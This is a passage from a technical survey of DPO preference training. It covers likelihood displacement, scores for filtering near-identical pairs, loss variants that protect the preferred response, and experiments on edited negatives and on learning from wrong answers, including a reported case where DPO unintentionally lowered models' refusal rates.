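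### Words after the edit

Yuan and colleagues also analysed a pair of responses that differ by one token in the middle. They simplified the model so that training adjusts the logits directly, and assumed that the later tokens are more likely after the correct token than after the wrong one. After one DPO step, the probabilities of the tokens before the edit stay the same, the probability of the correct token rises, and the probability of each later token in the preferred response falls. If there are enough later tokens, the preferred response as a whole becomes less likely.

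The words after the edit lose probability because DPO pushes them in opposite directions in two similar contexts. It pushes "clips" up after 72 and down after 62. The downward push is stronger because the model gives "clips" a lower probability after 62. In the simplified model, that push also carries over to the context with 72.

With the probabilities from the clips example, the push on 72 in the simplified model is $1 - 0.90 + 0.01 = 0.11$ units. If a single other token takes the rest of the probability, the push on "clips" is $-0.005$ units, so it would take 22 such words to cancel the gain at the edit. If the probability of "clips" after 62 were 0.50 instead of 0.90, the push would be $-0.045$ units and three words would be enough. An edit is therefore riskier if it makes the text after it implausible.

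They tested the prediction by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. The two responses differed only in the word "positive" or "negative", with varying amounts of text around it:

- The preferred response's probability rose only when each response was a single word.
- It fell when the word "sentiment" followed.
- It fell further when the response continued with "sentiment based on my judgement".

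The gradients also matched expectations, pointing in opposing directions at "positive" and "negative" and in nearly the same direction at some of the shared words.

The test supports the pattern better than it supports the formula. In the two cases with extra words, the measured gradients met the condition for the preferred response's probability to rise, but it fell. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the approximation for a single small step is too loose in these cases.

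When an edit falls in the middle of a clinical summary or image description, hundreds of words shared by both responses can follow it. Ending both responses at or near the error, as RISE does, avoids most of this shared text.

### A case with three tokens

Even when both responses are a single token, DPO can lower the probability of the preferred one. Suppose a model can answer only No, Never or Yes, and training teaches it to prefer No to Never. Each token's output vector has two entries, and each logit also includes a constant that sets the starting probabilities. The vector for No minus the vector for Never is $(-1, 1) - (-2, 1) = (1, 0)$. Moving the hidden state by 0.5 in this direction changes each token's logit by half the first entry of its vector.

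| Token | Output vector | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (−1, 1) | 0.80 | −0.5 | 0.61 |
| Never (rejected) | (−2, 1) | 0.10 | −1.0 | 0.05 |
| Yes | (2, 1) | 0.10 | +1.0 | 0.34 |

The ratio of No to Never rises from 8 to about 13, so the margin grows by 0.5 and the DPO loss falls. But No, the preferred answer, has become less likely, and most of the lost probability has gone to its opposite, Yes. Because No and Never have similar vectors, subtracting one from the other removes most of what they share, and what remains happens to point towards Yes.

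The entanglement condition predicts the same result. At the start, the gradients with respect to the hidden state are $(-0.2, 0)$ for No and $(-1.2, 0)$ for Never. Their inner product, 0.24, lies between their squared norms, 0.04 and 1.44, so both tokens lose probability.

Real training also changes the output vectors, which the example holds fixed. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, prove that if only the output vectors changed and the hidden state stayed fixed, the preferred token in a single-token pair could never lose probability. Whether it does in practice depends on which has the stronger effect, the change in the hidden state or the change in the output vectors. The proof also counts against an earlier explanation by Ren and Sutherland, that displacement happens because pushing down an unlikely response moves probability to whatever is already likely.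 They assumed a fixed hidden state, and displacement cannot happen under that assumption.

### Experiments with one-token answers

Razin and colleagues looked for the same effect in real models. Each prompt contained a statement and asked whether the model would say it, and the answer was one token. After a short round of SFT, they ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt with $\beta$ set to 0.1. They repeated this with ten prompts for each pair of answers and dropped any run in which the loss ever rose. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability, averaged over the runs, and any tokens with a different meaning that were among those whose probability rose most.

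| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Preferred token's probability | Gainers with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.77 | |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

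Displacement occurred for every pair, but probability shifted to tokens with a different meaning only when the two answers were similar. When the answers were "Yes" and "No", it shifted to harmless variants such as "yes" in lower case or with a space before it.

These results show that several previously proposed causes of displacement are not necessary for it. Displacement occurred with one training example and one-token responses, even in an 8B model, which has ample capacity to learn one answer. It also occurred without the initial SFT, although only Gemma-2B then moved towards tokens with a different meaning.

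Each fall is the largest drop between any two steps, so the falls look less alarming over the whole of training. In OLMo-1B's runs with No and Never, Yes had gained 0.40 on average after 5 steps, but by step 25 " no" with a leading space had gained 0.90, and the model was again giving the intended answer. Llama-3-8B's Sure ended training 0.86 above its starting point on average. The swing towards the opposite answer was brief, but a developer who stopped training during it would be left with a model that had shifted towards that answer.

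In Razin and colleagues' theory, a third token gains the most probability when its output vector points in the same direction as the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. For No and Never in Gemma-2B, that difference had a length of only 0.16 along No's vector and 3.14 at right angles to it, so almost all of training's push had little to do with making No more likely.

Numbers in an edited sum could behave the same way. The output vectors for 72 and 62 are probably similar, and a push along their difference might make some third number more likely. Razin and colleagues note that almost any displacement is harmful in mathematics, because only a few responses are correct. In RISE, though, removing the likelihood term barely lowered Qwen2-7B's MATH score, so any displacement there did little damage.

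### Measuring similarity with hidden states

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues' theory adds a dependence on the hidden states. They condensed this into the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle S_w, S_l \rangle - \lVert S_w \rVert^2$$

$S_w$ is the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the preferred response, and $S_l$ is the same sum for the rejected response. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability. Computing the score takes one pass of the model over the data and no training.

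The score simplifies the full theorem, in which every product of two hidden states has its own coefficient, which can be positive or negative. Razin and colleagues set all the coefficients to 1 because, on average, over 69% of them were positive in the models and datasets they checked.

To test the score, they used the same three models and two collections of preference pairs, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. They ranked the pairs by CHES and picked groups of 512 from the bottom, the top and three points in between. Then they trained a separate copy of the model on each group for one pass. The preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores, without exception on UltraFeedback, and gained probability in groups with low scores.

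Length explains part of this. Nearly all the inner products between hidden states were positive, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms and gets a higher score. The ten highest-scoring pairs for Llama-3-8B include a word problem with a preferred solution of 210 tokens and a rejected one of 425. The ten lowest-scoring pairs include a soup recipe of 508 tokens paired with a useless reply of 16. When Razin and colleagues later used the score as a filter, they replaced the sums with averages to remove this bias.

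### Edit distance as a predictor

Razin and colleagues found that the edit distance between two responses, adjusted for length, did not predict displacement, in which the preferred response loses probability. When they repeated their test with pairs ranked by this measure, the preferred responses gained probability at almost every level, and the few losses were small. According to Yuan and colleagues, the early 2024 paper that introduced DPO-Positive, a variant of DPO with extra protection for the preferred response, had reported that preferred responses lost probability when the two responses in each pair were only a few edits apart. Razin and colleagues describe that evidence as coming from controlled settings.

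That result has little bearing on edited negatives, because even the closest pairs in UltraFeedback differ far more than the clips pair does, as Jiang and colleagues measured. Razin and colleagues found that edit distance is uninformative among responses that differ a lot, which is compatible with the earlier observation about pairs that differ by a token or two.

CHES also has limits for such pairs. If both responses end at the changed token, the model predicts both from the same hidden states, so $S_w$ and $S_l$ are equal and the score is 0. This holds whether the edit swaps No for Never or Yes for No, although those two swaps had very different results in the one-token experiments. The swaps differ in the output vectors of their tokens, which CHES leaves out.

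If the score uses averages instead of sums, a near-identical pair still scores close to 0. If the two averages have the same norm, 0 is also the highest possible score, and unrelated responses score below it. A filter that keeps only the lowest-scoring pairs would therefore discard most edited negatives, whether or not the edit was harmful.

### Refusals that turned into compliance

Many of the response pairs in Razin and colleagues' best-known experiment are close in meaning, though none were made by editing. They wanted to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse more unsafe requests. For each of about 370 requests from SORRY-Bench, a test of refusal behaviour, the model being trained wrote two responses. A judge model labelled each as a refusal or not, and refusals became the preferred responses. The models were already fairly safe, so for over 70% of the requests both responses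 were refusals, and a scoring model chose the preferred one.

After one pass of DPO, Llama refused 33.4% of the training requests, down from 74.4%, and Gemma refused 54.8%, down from 80.5%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on requests held out of training. For example, one request asked for an email inviting retired women to join a pyramid scheme. Llama's two original responses were short refusals that differed mainly in wording, but after training to prefer one of them, it wrote the email.

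As in the case of No, Never and Yes, training made one refusal less likely, the other became less likely with it, and compliance became more likely. Razin and colleagues found that refusal rates dropped whether they trained only on pairs of refusals or only on pairs of compliant responses. They used the largest learning rate that still reduced the loss, so a lower rate might have reduced refusals less.

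Unlike these rejected refusals, an edited negative contains a definite error. But editing a good refusal into a slightly worse one, for example by making it curt, would create the same kind of pair.

### What filtering changed

As a remedy, the researchers ranked the pairs by the length-adjusted CHES score and trained on only the lowest 5%, or about 18 pairs. This mainly removed pairs of two refusals or two compliant responses, which mostly ranked higher than pairs with one of each. Refusal rates then rose instead of dropping, and they rose more than when the researchers kept all the pairs and added a likelihood term to the loss. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusals fell again when the researchers kept more than that.

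The preferred responses nevertheless continued to lose probability. The table gives the average change in their log-probability on the training data.

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO on the lowest 5% by CHES | −45.7 | −27.7 |
| DPO on all pairs with a likelihood term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on refusals against compliant responses | +54.6 | +24.9 |

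The last row uses responses that other models wrote and people labelled. With those pairs, the preferred refusals became more probable and refusal rates did not drop.

Filtering thus worked mainly by changing where the lost probability went. When the rejected response complies with the request, probability lost by the preferred refusal can go to other refusals. A drop in the preferred response's log-probability therefore doesn't prove harm, and a developer also needs to check what the model writes instead.

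The comparison does not include a model trained on a random 5% of the pairs. Training on 18 pairs instead of 370 could by itself have prevented some of the damage, though it would not explain why refusals rose. The filter also discarded 95% of the data, which would be a serious loss for someone who had made those pairs deliberately.

### Many pairs at once

Training on many pairs can also cause displacement, because an update for one pair affects the others. Kim and colleagues took one step of DPO on a single pair. The preferred response became more likely, the rejected one became less likely, and unrelated responses hardly changed, but a response similar in meaning to the preferred one also became more likely. When they took one step on the whole dataset, many preferred responses became less likely. They attribute this to overlap in meaning between responses from different pairs. Razin and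 colleagues had seen displacement with one pair, but over many steps, so both results can be true.

In Razin and colleagues' theory for one-token responses, a preferred token tends to lose probability if it is the rejected token for another prompt. It can also lose probability when the two pairs have no token in common, because training on one prompt makes that prompt's preferred token more likely on other prompts. Numerical edits will often create the first kind of conflict, since 62 is a wrong total for Natalia's clips but the right answer to some other problem. A large and varied set of edits should balance this out, because each number would be preferred about as often as it is rejected.

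Later papers mostly treat displacement as established. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites 11 papers when describing DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both responses towards zero. Explanations still vary, and *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) points to earlier analysis in which the outcome depends heavily on the SFT model that DPO starts from. *ACPO* (2026) also addresses the same problem in models that process images, and *LeanPO* (2025) argues that the repetition in video data makes it worse.

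Recent work accepts Razin and colleagues' explanation of displacement but does not always agree that similar pairs should be filtered out. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also links displacement to responses that are similar by the model's own measures, but it argues that such pairs may still contain useful local information even when a margin-based loss handles them badly. This argument fits edited negatives well, because a one-token edit identifies exactly which token is wrong, and it is a reason to change the loss before discarding the pairs.

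## Loss functions that protect the preferred response

Researchers have changed the DPO loss in several ways to keep the preferred response from losing probability. Some of the new losses reward a high probability for that response, while others weaken the push against the rejected response or give some tokens more weight. Researchers developed most of these losses on ordinary preference data, in which the two responses differ throughout. The main exception is TAB-PO, which Fodeh and colleagues designed for pairs that differ in only a few tokens and compared with six other losses on such pairs.

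### Rewarding the preferred response

The simplest remedy is a likelihood term, which adds the SFT loss on the preferred response to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the term and is hard to choose. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO* that the gradient now raises the preferred response's log-probability with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta \cdot \text{margin}) + \alpha$. With the common settings $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, DPO contributes 0.05 to this weight at first and less as the margin grows, while the likelihood term always contributes 1, so training is mostly SFT. When they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback, this loss pushed the preferred responses towards a probability of 100% and moved the model far from the reference model.

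The balance also depends on whether the likelihood term sums the tokens' log-probabilities, as in this formula, or averages them. Averaging over a 200-token response gives each token a weight of 0.005, a tenth of DPO's initial 0.05, so the same $\alpha$ can make the term dominant or minor.

DPO-Positive adds a penalty only if the preferred response has become less likely than it was under the reference model:

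$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(g_w - g_l - \lambda \max(0, -g_w))\big)$$

The likelihood term in RISE switches on under the same condition. Cho and colleagues object that the DPO-Positive loss can still approach its minimum just by making the rejected response less and less likely. They trained a tiny network on four prompts with four possible responses each. DPO-Positive kept the preferred responses from losing probability, but it hardly raised the preferred response's probability for one prompt, and it failed to suppress some responses that appeared in no pair.

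Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, drop the reference model and combine a likelihood term with two other parts. Let $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ be the average log-probability per token of the preferred and rejected responses, $\Delta$ the difference $\ell_w - \ell_l$, and $p_t$ the probability of each rejected token. With their settings, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -0.1\,\ell_w + 0.1 \cdot \underset{t}{\text{mean}}\big[\text{softplus}(-\log p_t - 1.25)^{2.5}\big] + \max(0,\, 1.5 - \Delta)\;\sigma\big(-2.5\,(\Delta - 1)\big)$$

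The function $\text{softplus}(z) = \log(1 + e^z)$ is a smooth version of $\max(0, z)$. The middle part keeps the tokens of the rejected response from becoming extremely unlikely, because many of them are ordinary good language. The last part widens the gap between the responses until it reaches 1.5.

Afanasyev and Iov trained models of 3B and 4B parameters on UltraFeedback. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades answers out of 10, Gemma3-4B scored 5.15 after DPO and 6.15 after SLIME. It scored 5.21 when trained with SLIME without the likelihood term, so that term accounts for nearly all of the advantage over DPO. Removing any other part of SLIME lowered the score by at most 0.41. However, the pairs came from a portion of UltraFeedback that the model had not seen during SFT, and the experiments did not include a model given only more SFT on those preferred responses.

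With these settings, SLIME would work badly on edited negatives. If the wrong total in the clips pair has a probability of 1%, the middle part of the loss pushes that probability up more strongly than the last part pushes it down, so training would make the error more likely.

### Weakening the push against the rejected response

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected response's gain by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1:

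$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(g_w - f g_l)\big)$$

In the earlier example of gradient entanglement, with squared norms of 5 and 10 and an inner product of 7, DPO lowered the preferred response's log-probability by 2 units and the rejected response's by 3. With $f = 0.9$, the preferred response's log-probability changes by $5 - 0.9 \times 7 = -1.3$ and the rejected response's by $7 - 0.9 \times 10 = -2$. The preferred response's log-probability falls less than before, but the margin grows by only 0.7 instead of 1. With $f = 0.7$, the preferred response's log-probability rises by 0.1, but the margin also grows by only 0.1.

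Yang and colleagues derive this trade-off for a single training step. It arises when the two gradients have a positive inner product, as they did for 71% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs under a Llama-3-8B model after SFT. The held-out preferred responses had a perplexity of 4.5 after training with $f = 0.95$, compared with 19.0 after DPO (lower means more likely).

The benefit to answer quality was less clear. Llama-3-8B scored 6.51 on MT-Bench after DPO, 6.74 with $f = 0.9$ and 6.44 with $f = 0.95$. For Qwen2-7B, no constant factor beat DPO, but a factor that rose from 0.95 to 1 during training did. With a factor of 1.05, Llama soon produced unreadable text.

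Bounded-DPO, which Cho and colleagues propose, instead limits how much the loss can fall by making the rejected response less likely. It replaces the policy's probability for that response with a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's. In terms of gains, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(g_w - \log(\lambda e^{g_l} + 1 - \lambda)\big)\Big)$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, even a rejected response with a probability of zero contributes only $-\log 0.5 = 0.69$ to the expression that replaces the margin. Anything beyond that has to come from the preferred response. If the loss for a pair never rises, the preferred response is also guaranteed to keep at least a fraction $1 - \lambda$ of its starting probability, here half. But the proof covers only a single pair, and in training on many pairs the loss for any one of them can rise.

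The table shows how each loss changes from its starting value under two outcomes with the same margin of 2, with $\beta$ set to 0.1. A positive number means the loss discourages the outcome.

| Loss | Preferred gains 0.5, rejected loses 1.5 | Preferred loses 1, rejected loses 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.095 | −0.095 |
| DPO with a likelihood term, α = 1 | −0.595 | +0.905 |
| DPO-Positive, λ = 5 | −0.095 | +0.161 |
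| DPO-Shift, f = 0.9 | −0.088 | −0.081 |
| Bounded-DPO, λ = 0.5 | −0.048 | +0.018 |

DPO-Shift still rewards the second outcome nearly as much as the first, so it reduces displacement without ruling it out.

Cho and colleagues compared four of these losses on ordinary preference data. On the instruction-following test IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.7 after DPO, 72.5 after DPO-Positive, 73.5 with a likelihood term and 74.3 after Bounded-DPO. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 27.5% after DPO, 29.0% after DPO-Positive, 26.9% with a likelihood term and 30.0% after Bounded-DPO. Bounded-DPO scored highest on both tests, but its lead was small given that each result comes from a single training run.

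Neither DPO-Shift nor Bounded-DPO has results on edited negatives. Yang and colleagues quote an UltraFeedback pair in which both responses are the single word "Female". A model trained with DPO learns nothing from this pair because the upward push on the preferred response and the downward push on the rejected one cancel. With DPO-Shift at $f = 0.9$, a tenth of the upward push remains, so training makes the answer more likely. The same would happen to all the text before an edit. Bounded-DPO with $\lambda = 0.5$ would leave half of the upward push at first, and more as the rejected response became less likely. As a side effect, both losses include some SFT on the text that near-identical pairs share, even though neither formula has a separate likelihood term.

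### Penalizing some rejected tokens less

A rejected response usually contains much that is correct. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, estimate for each of its tokens whether a penalty would interfere with learning the preferred response. They compute the gradient of the token's log-probability and take its inner product with two other gradients, one for the preferred response in the same pair and one averaged over all preferred responses. The larger of the two results is the token's score, $s_t$. A high score means that pushing the token down would also push preferred text down, so the token gets a low weight:

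$$w_t = \sigma\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'} |s_{t'}|}\right)$$

The weight multiplies the token's contribution to the rejected response's gain. Because the fraction lies between −1 and 1, the weights range from 0.27 to 0.73, so every rejected token gets a smaller penalty than in DPO.

Dutulescu and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B on about 209,000 pairs from the model's own DPO data. With $\beta = 0.1$, the average score over 11 tests of mathematics, reasoning, code and knowledge was 39.9 after SFT, 41.0 after DPO and 42.0 after GAW-PO. Two tests accounted for most of GAW-PO's gain over DPO, and the score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 33.3 to 29.8. The difference was much larger at the smaller $\beta$ of 0.002, where GAW-PO averaged 47.8 and DPO lost nearly all of its performance.

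They also tried random weights and a single weight for all rejected tokens, with the same average as their own weights, and both did worse. Since using a single weight is the same as DPO-Shift, this suggests that it matters which tokens the loss down-weights. Computing the weights takes about 63 GPU-hours and is done once, compared with 40 for a training run.

The idea seems well suited to edited negatives, because tokens before the edit have the same gradient in both responses and would mostly get low weights. But nobody has tested it on them, and the low weights would again leave an upward push on the probability of the shared text. Dutulescu and colleagues compare their method with AAO, which takes less compute and avoids penalizing rejected tokens that have a close match anywhere in the preferred response, regardless of context. AAO would work poorly for an edit that swaps two numbers,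 since both misplaced numbers also appear in the preferred response.

### How TAB-PO's barrier works

TAB-PO leaves the DPO loss unchanged and adds a likelihood term, called a barrier, for only some tokens of the preferred response:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{t \in S} -\log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})$$

The set $S$ contains every token of the preferred response whose probability under the current policy is below a threshold $\tau$. If $S$ is empty, the barrier is zero. In the main settings, $\tau$ is 0.87 and both $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are 0.5. The program selects the tokens again at each step, so a token leaves $S$ once its probability passes 0.87 and returns if its probability drops below that value again.

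Fodeh and colleagues tested TAB-PO on two kinds of structured record. In PV-Miner, a model assigns a broad code and a narrower sub-code to passages in messages between patients and clinicians. In SciERC, it extracts the technical terms in a scientific text, the relations between them and the mentions that refer to the same thing. The rejected records are valid but contain errors, such as a label the model often confuses with the right one, a missing or extra record, or a wrong link.

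Suppose a preferred record has 200 tokens and the model gives five of them a probability below 0.87. The barrier raises the probability of each of the five with a weight of $0.5/5 = 0.1$ and does not affect the other 195. If one of the five is the label that the edit changed, DPO also raises its probability, at first with a weight of 0.25. By the time the margin reaches 8, DPO's weight has fallen to 0.009, less than a tenth of the barrier's, so later in training the loss is mostly SFT on uncertain tokens.

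Those tokens need not have lost any probability. DPO-Positive compares the whole response's probability with its starting value, but the barrier compares each token's probability with a fixed level, so it also trains tokens that the model was unsure of from the start. Some of these tokens come before the edit, and Fodeh and colleagues note that DPO's gradients for them cancel, which would leave any uncertainty from SFT uncorrected. They present the barrier as a remedy.

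The barrier mostly selects the important tokens without being given a list of them. Fodeh and colleagues tracked its selections and found it most active on labels, quoted passages and links, particularly early in training. These tokens make up about 20% of a PV-Miner record and 13% of a SciERC record. The barrier was less active on brackets and quotation marks, and weak on repeated field names, which makes sense if the model has learned the format but is still unsure of the content. Labels and links also received a larger share of the gradient than with the other losses, but adding SFT on uncertain tokens would cause this even if the model learned nothing more from the rejected records.

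### Seven losses on the same edited pairs

The table shows the change in F1 relative to the SFT model. F1 combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model finds. Each figure is a mean over three runs.

| Loss | PV-Miner codes, Llama-3.1-8B | PV-Miner codes, Qwen2.5-7B | SciERC relations, Llama-3.1-8B | SciERC relations, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
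| DPO | +0.25 | −1.70 | +0.51 | −0.19 |
| DPO-Positive | +0.33 | −1.55 | +0.49 | +2.20 |
| IPO | −66.35 | −33.95 | −0.05 | +0.62 |
| Cal-DPO | −1.67 | −2.72 | +0.15 | +0.64 |
| TDPO | −1.21 | −1.38 | +0.57 | +0.04 |
| TI-DPO | +0.70 | −0.55 | −1.01 | +2.38 |
| TAB-PO | +3.89 | +4.47 | +6.08 | +8.29 |

IPO trains the margin towards a fixed target, and Cal-DPO calibrates the size of the gains as well as the difference between them. TDPO limits how far the model's predictions for each token can drift, and TI-DPO weights each token by its estimated importance.

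TAB-PO had the best score in 39 of 42 comparisons across six models from 1.5B to 70B parameters. The other losses mostly stayed within two or three points of the SFT model, apart from IPO on PV-Miner, where it cut Llama-3.3-70B's score from 83.7 to 8.5. Near-identical pairs alone can't explain the collapse, because IPO did little harm on SciERC, whose pairs were also near-identical. Unsuitable settings for PV-Miner seem a more likely cause.

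DPO-Positive did about as well as DPO in three of the four columns, even though it directly penalizes lowering the probability of the preferred response. Either whole preferred responses were not losing much probability, or those losses did little harm.

### Preference signal or more supervised training?

Fodeh and colleagues say the barrier protects against DPO lowering the probability of correct tokens. Protection can prevent damage, but most of TAB-PO's gain is improvement over the SFT model. On SciERC relations, Llama-3.1-8B already scored 0.51 points higher after DPO than after SFT, and TAB-PO added another 5.57 points. The model must have learned something new, either from the rejected records, once the barrier had made DPO safer, or from the barrier itself, which is further SFT on tokens that are hard for the model.

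Training with the barrier alone, without the DPO loss, would help distinguish these explanations. The ablations in the paper's appendix do not include such a run, or a model given additional ordinary SFT. They vary one setting at a time, and their baseline scores match those of Llama-3.2-3B, whose F1 on PV-Miner after SFT was 75.1 for codes and 69.6 for sub-codes.

| TAB-PO on PV-Miner | Codes (F1) | Sub-codes (F1) |
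|---|---|---|
| Main settings | 80.5 | 78.1 |
| Barrier weight 0.1 | 79.1 | 77.0 |
| Barrier weight 2.0 | 81.6 | 80.8 |
| Threshold 0.25 | 61.6 | 48.6 |
| Threshold 0.50 | 78.5 | 76.5 |
| Rejected records with a missing record | 80.8 | 77.8 |
| Rejected records with an extra record | 80.0 | 77.9 |
| Three rejected records per input | 83.6 | 82.6 |

The kind of error made little difference. In the main settings, the edits replaced a code or sub-code with a wrong one. When the edits deleted or added a record instead, the model became about as good at choosing codes and sub-codes. This suggests that TAB-PO doesn't work mainly by contrasting right and wrong labels, because pairs without wrong labels in the same places should then have helped less. A stronger barrier also improved both scores, though it made almost no difference on SciERC.

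The result with three rejected records is the best evidence that the preference signal helps, since more varied errors could teach the model more distinctions. But each extra pair probably also applied the barrier to the same preferred record again, which could also explain the result.

DPO, which has no barrier, scored 74.8 for codes on the same model, far above the 61.6 scored with a barrier threshold of 0.25. This makes it hard to accept Fodeh and colleagues' conclusion that the drop at that threshold proves the barrier is essential. The score may have dropped because the barrier averages over the tokens it selects. With a low threshold, it may select only one or two very unlikely tokens, which then receive its entire weight.

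A second set of experiments separates the components better. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a similar barrier, with a threshold of 0.66, to train a family of models called PVminerLLM2 on edited PV-Miner records. They also gave codes, sub-codes and quoted passages extra weight in the preference loss, doubled the weight of tokens that differed between the two records, and gave more weight to examples with rare codes. They tested each component separately on Qwen2.5-1.5B:

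| Training | Codes (F1) | Sub-codes (F1) | Passages (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 76.97 | 71.96 | 84.80 |
| DPO | 70.24 | 64.44 | 83.27 |
| DPO, rare codes weighted | 72.43 | 67.52 | 84.10 |
| DPO, tokens weighted | 74.97 | 68.01 | 83.07 |
| DPO with the barrier | 77.88 | 74.35 | 84.13 |
| All components | 81.40 | 75.46 | 85.54 |

DPO made the model worse here, but for codes, adding the barrier brought it to 0.91 points above SFT. Token weighting alone recovered less and left the model worse than after SFT. The weighting removes formatting from the preference loss altogether, which makes it a more realistic test of whether too much of DPO's update goes to formatting. Since the model was still worse, formatting was not the only problem. The full combination gained 4.43 points for codes, which suggests that the components work better together, but this experiment also has no run without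 the preference loss.

The barrier may mainly complete what SFT left unfinished, in which case a better SFT model would gain less from it. The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B in the two papers fit this pattern. In the TAB-PO experiments, its F1 for codes rose from 73.4 after SFT to 78.8. In the PVminerLLM2 experiments, it started from 77.0 and reached 77.9 with the barrier alone. The comparison is only suggestive, because the threshold and other settings also differed. TAB-PO's largest gain on SciERC relations, 15.8 points, was also with Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had scored only 22.5 after SFT.

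In the RISE experiments on mathematics, too, SFT alone achieved most of the gain. But RISE hardly needed its likelihood term, perhaps because its edited responses end with the altered step, whereas a structured record can continue for hundreds of tokens after a wrong label. A developer who can end both responses at the edit may not need a special loss. If the output has to be complete, the barrier is a reasonable choice, but it is worth first training with the barrier alone for the same number of steps to find out whether the rejected responses add anything.

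## How the choice of negatives changes what the model learns

DPO uses preferred and rejected responses in the same loss, which makes it hard to tell how much a model learns from each. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, separated the two by training two copies of a model with SFT. One copy learned from questions with right answers, and the other learned from the same questions with wrong answers. To choose among the options in a test question, they gave each option $y$ the score

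$$\log \pi_{\text{right}}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{wrong}}(y \mid x)$$

An option scores highly if it is much more likely under the copy trained on right answers than under the copy trained on wrong ones.

### Near misses in multiple-choice tests

Most of the experiments used Mistral-7B and ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, 6,615 for training and 1,172 for testing. In one question, the model has to pick which substance is a compound. The right answer is table salt, and a wrong option is salt water. Hamdan and Yuret also used HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a short text.

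| Model and test | Untrained (%) | SFT on right answers (%) | Both copies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ARC | 60.0 | 66.3 | 81.2 |
| Mistral-7B, HellaSwag | 83.2 | 84.7 | 96.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ARC | 52.2 | 54.9 | 73.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HellaSwag | 73.1 | 72.5 | 90.7 |

On ARC, doubling the number of wrong answers from 64 to 128 raised Mistral's accuracy by nearly 15 points, with only eight more training updates. Doubling the number of right answers in SFT added less than one point on average. Accuracy rose in much the same way when the untrained model replaced the copy trained on right answers, so right answers were hardly needed. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model already had the knowledge, since a few hundred wrong answers could not have supplied it.

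The scoring method probably explains part of the jump. Before either copy is trained, the two are identical and every option scores zero, so accuracy has to rise sharply at some point as they diverge. Subtraction also removes a bias towards common phrases, which are likely under both copies whether or not they answer the question.

The researchers compared three sources of wrong answers. Wrong options from the same question (near misses) worked best. Answers to other science questions, such as "reduce the energy requirements", came second. Unrelated phrases from HellaSwag, such as "is playing the piano", came last, but still brought accuracy to about 70%, above the 66.3% from SFT. Those phrases contain no scientific mistakes, so their benefit is more likely to come from the subtraction than from anything the model learned about science.

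Changes in probability on the test questions help explain why near misses were best. SFT on right answers made right answers more likely and irrelevant ones less likely, but it hardly lowered the probability of plausible wrong answers. In the copy trained on wrong answers, plausible wrong answers became much more likely and right answers less likely, even though that copy had seen no right answers. Subtracting its log-probabilities therefore mainly lowers the scores of the plausible wrong answers, which SFT had left almost as likely as before.

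The HellaSwag results need more caution. People wrote HellaSwag's correct endings and a language model wrote the incorrect ones, so the second copy may have partly learned to recognize machine-written text.

All these results come from choosing among given options with two models, which cannot easily generate text together. Neither copy had any training that directly lowered a response's probability, as DPO does. There is a mathematical connection, though. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, prove that if a developer samples preferred and rejected responses independently, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is

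$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of preferred and rejected responses, and Hamdan and Yuret's score estimates the logarithm of their ratio. In principle, DPO builds the same comparison into a single model, but it does so through small training steps that can disturb other probabilities.

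### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes a "squeezing effect". When training lowers the probability of one token, most of the lost probability goes to the token that was already the most likely, and the other tokens usually lose probability too. The effect is worst when the rejected token was already unlikely.

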